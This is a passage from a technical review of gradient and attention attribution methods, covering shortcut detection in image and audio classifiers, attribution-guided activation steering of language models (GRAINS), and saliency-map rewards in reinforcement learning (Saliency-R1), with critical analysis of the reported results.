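*Hide and Seek* (2026) plants a shortcut in images by adding a block of solid colour in a fixed position, with a different colour for each class. It trains separate classifiers with the block in 0% to 100% of the training images, in steps of 10%. As the block became more common, the classifiers relied on it more and became less accurate on images without it. If an attribution method works, its scores for the real contents of the images should shrink as that accuracy falls.

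This test requires attribution magnitudes to be correct and comparable between models, which is difficult for gradients. A classifier with a reliable shortcut is probably more confident, and confidence shrinks the gradient of the log-probability everywhere, so the scores could fall even if the model still used the same parts of the image.

For audio, *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers* (2026) uses sounds that naturally occur together as shortcuts. Two of its training sets share the same clips for four classes and differ only in the applause clips, which also contain laughter in one set. Other pairs of sets combine dogs with clocks, and cars with male speech. These shortcuts are more realistic than nonsense words, but we can be less sure that a model relies on them, because it could still learn to recognise the applause itself. To check, we would have to compare its accuracy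 on applause with and without laughter.

Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, score explanations against the annotated times of sound events. After tuning methods that need only the model's outputs, they got close to perfect explanations in some cases. They also used the explanations to uncover spurious correlations, but an explanation that correctly reveals one can score badly against the annotations. For example, if a model recognises applause by the laughter that accompanies it, a faithful map marks the laughter instead of the annotated applause.

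A single attribution map may not be enough to recognise a shortcut, since a bright corner in one image could mean many things. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution over a whole dataset and compares the rankings of three models, using permutation tests to rule out chance. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) instead traces a prediction back to regions of particular training images, and reports that this reveals patch-based shortcuts that conventional attribution methods miss.

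### Steering a model's answers

GRAINS, which Nguyen and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in 2026, uses attributions to build a correction that it adds to a model's internal vectors. It starts from about 50 examples, each with a preferred and a dispreferred response, such as a true and a false answer. Integrated gradients of the difference in log-probability give every input token a signed score. Nguyen and colleagues then build the correction as follows:

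1. Take the $k$ tokens that most favour the preferred response and the $k$ that most favour the other one. They use $k = 3$ for text models and 20 for vision-language models.
2. Replace the first group with a baseline and record how the vector at the last input position changes in each layer. Do the same for the second group.
3. For each group and layer, find the first principal component of these changes, which is the direction in which they vary most across the examples. Call the two directions $v^+$ and $v^-$, and let $v = v^+ - v^-$.
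4. While the model writes an answer, add a multiple of $v$ to the vector $h$ at every position in that layer, and restore its original length:

$$\tilde h = (h + \lambda v)\,\frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert h + \lambda v \rVert}.$$

These formulas don't determine the sign of a principal component, so anyone implementing the method must choose a rule for setting it. Once the correction has been computed, steering requires no gradients, and it slowed text generation by less than 4%.

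The table compares GRAINS with LoRA and CAA. LoRA fine-tunes a small set of extra weights, here for only ten iterations. CAA steers a model with the average difference between its internal vectors for good and bad answers. The text scores are average accuracies on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and faithfulness to a supplied passage. The other two columns are averages over three vision-language models.

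| Method | Text, Llama-3.1-8B | Text, Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Preference for safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 51.1% | 55.4% | 0.538 | 47.6% |
| LoRA | 56.5% | 60.6% | 0.497 | 51.6% |
| CAA | 57.6% | 59.7% | 0.547 | 49.3% |
| GRAINS | 59.8% | 62.2% | 0.476 | 53.6% |

GRAINS has the best averages, but it did not score best in every comparison. The paper reports that it had the lowest hallucination rate on all three vision-language models, but on Qwen2.5-VL its rate was 0.473, higher than LoRA's 0.461 and another steering method's 0.465. GRAINS did little harm to performance on other tasks. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it lowered Llama's accuracy from 69.27% to 69.15%, while CAA lowered it to 51.49%.

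These gains alone don't validate the attributions, because the preference pairs could make almost any choice of tokens useful. Nguyen and colleagues therefore repeated the text tests on Llama with other ways of choosing tokens.

| How they chose the tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No steering | 50.08% |
| At random | 52.81% |
| Plain gradient | 55.36% |
| SmoothGrad | 58.17% |
| Integrated gradients | 59.75% |

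Random tokens gave more than a quarter of the improvement that integrated gradients did. The remaining 6.94 points are evidence that the attributions identified tokens the model's preference depends on. The comparison doesn't include tokens chosen by attention, so it doesn't show that gradients are necessary. The unsteered score for toxicity differs between this table and the main results, where the unsteered average is 51.11%.

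The plain gradient was at a disadvantage because steering requires signed scores to divide the tokens into two groups. Nguyen and colleagues presumably got these scores by summing each token's gradient components, and this kind of score did badly on the planted shortcuts in BERT. The gradient norm did well there, but it has no sign, so it can't divide the tokens. SmoothGrad was much more useful for steering than in the speech timing tests, where it didn't help.

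There is no such ablation for images, but the researchers tried choosing tokens from only one modality. On LLaVA-1.6, the preference for safe responses was 46.5% with only image tokens, 44.3% with only text tokens and 48.4% with the top tokens of either kind. On Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 56.3%, 56.4% and 58.9%. Ranking the two kinds of token together therefore helped, even though their scores depend on each modality's baseline.

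### Rewarding the right map

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, train a vision-language model to have better maps. Their maps don't use gradients. Like VTRACE, the method works with what attention adds to the model's internal vectors, and it calculates how much each image patch directly adds to the logit of the next token. Leaving out normalisation, the contribution of patch $p$ is

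$$c_p = \sum_{\ell,h} \alpha_p^{(\ell,h)}\, u^\top W^{(\ell,h)} h_p^{(\ell-1)},$$

where $\alpha_p$ is the attention to the patch in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, $h_p$ is the patch's vector, $W$ is the head's transformation of that vector, and $u$ is the output vector of the predicted token. The method sets negative contributions to zero. For a full response, it multiplies the attention from the reasoning to the image by the attention from the answer to the reasoning, so that the map follows evidence through the written reasoning.

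The reward is the share of the map inside a box that people drew around the relevant region. If $m_p$ is the map's value at patch $p$ and $B$ is the box,

$$r = \frac{\sum_{p \in B} m_p}{\sum_p m_p}.$$

A map that spreads attribution evenly over the image would score the fraction of the image inside the box, while a map with all its attribution on one patch inside the box would score 1. The reward therefore depends on placing attribution inside the box, but not on covering the whole box.

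Gong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on 272,881 examples of visual reasoning. They then used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to a question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward also includes points for a correct answer and for the required format. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The average over nine benchmarks is calculated from the individual scores.

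| Training | Average over nine benchmarks | Share of map inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 19.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 66.0 | 23.7% |
| Fine-tuning and GRPO, no map reward | 67.1 | 25.3% |
| The same, with plain attention maps in the reward | 67.8 | Not reported |
| The same, with Saliency-R1's maps in the reward | 68.6 | 30.1% |

The map reward added 1.5 points to the benchmark average. More than half of this came from SalBench, which asks models to find the odd one out in a picture. The average gain on the other eight benchmarks was about 0.8 points. Using plain attention maps in the reward instead gave nearly half of the improvement, so the reward helped even with a cruder attribution.

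Yuan and colleagues report a similar improvement with VTRACE. Their attribution-guided version of GRPO raised Qwen3-VL-4B's benchmark average from 63.99 to 65.27.

### Changing the model or only the map

The training rewarded the share of the map inside the box, so the increase in that share isn't evidence that the model uses the image better. Gong and colleagues observe that the fine-tuned model's long and repetitive reasoning may spread attention over irrelevant regions, and that reasoning became shorter with the map reward. Shorter reasoning could therefore raise the share even if the model used the image in the same way. None of the training variants rewarded a randomly placed box, which would have shown how much the location mattered.

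Damaging the image is a better test. The researchers added noise of two strengths to the foreground or background of test images and measured accuracy. Without noise, the original model was 70.8% accurate and the trained one 74.4%. Assuming stronger noise always does more harm, the drops in percentage points appear to be as follows.

| Noise | Original model | Saliency-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground, weaker | 10.0 | 16.4 |
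| Foreground, stronger | 20.3 | 25.5 |
| Background, weaker | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Background, stronger | 15.4 | 15.4 |

Gong and colleagues say that background noise hurt the trained model less than the original, but the trained model's drop wasn't smaller under any of the four conditions, however we assign the figures to them. Training did change the contrast between the two regions. It increased the drop from foreground noise by 5 to 6 points, and the drop from background noise by about one point or not at all.

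This suggests that the trained model does depend more on the foreground. With foreground noise it was less accurate than the original, so its higher starting accuracy doesn't fully explain its larger drop. But the trained model had also been fine-tuned and rewarded for correct answers, unlike the original, and either difference could have produced the same shift. The test needs to be repeated on the model trained with GRPO but without the map reward.

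*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained the map more directly. The logit lens converts a patch's internal vector into probabilities for words, and the paper added a training loss to improve the resulting maps. The maps became sharper and the models did better on tests of grounding and hallucination, so the training evidently changed more than the maps' appearance. Accuracy at answering questions about images stayed the same.

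Calculating gradient energy before and after such training would provide an independent check. The reward didn't involve gradients, so a shift of gradient energy towards the relevant region would suggest that training changed more than the rewarded map.

### What each use demands

| Use | What has to be right | What can be wrong | Can gradient energy do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a planted shortcut | The top one or two tokens | Signs, magnitudes and the rest of the ranking | Yes in BERT, less well in the LSTM |
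| Tracking reliance across models | Magnitudes, on a scale that all the models share | The exact ranking within an image | Only if confidence doesn't distort the magnitudes |
| Steering | The top few tokens and their signs | Exact magnitudes | No, because it has no sign |
| Rewarding a map | The share of the total in the right place | The ranking inside the region | Possibly, but at a higher cost |

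Suppose removing each of four tokens in turn changes the preference for a good answer by −5, +4, −1 and 0, and their gradient energies are 25, 16, 1 and 0. The energies correctly pick out the two tokens with the largest effects, which is enough to find a shortcut. They would be misleading for steering, because they don't show that the second token works against the good answer. It therefore makes sense to define the task before choosing an attribution method, as Bilodeau and colleagues advise.

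Speed also matters more in training than in finding shortcuts, because GRPO needs a map for every sampled response. Gong and colleagues sampled eight responses per question. Producing a response and its map took 2.59 seconds with their method and 4.52 seconds with AttnLRP, which needs a backward pass. Gradient energy would need one too.
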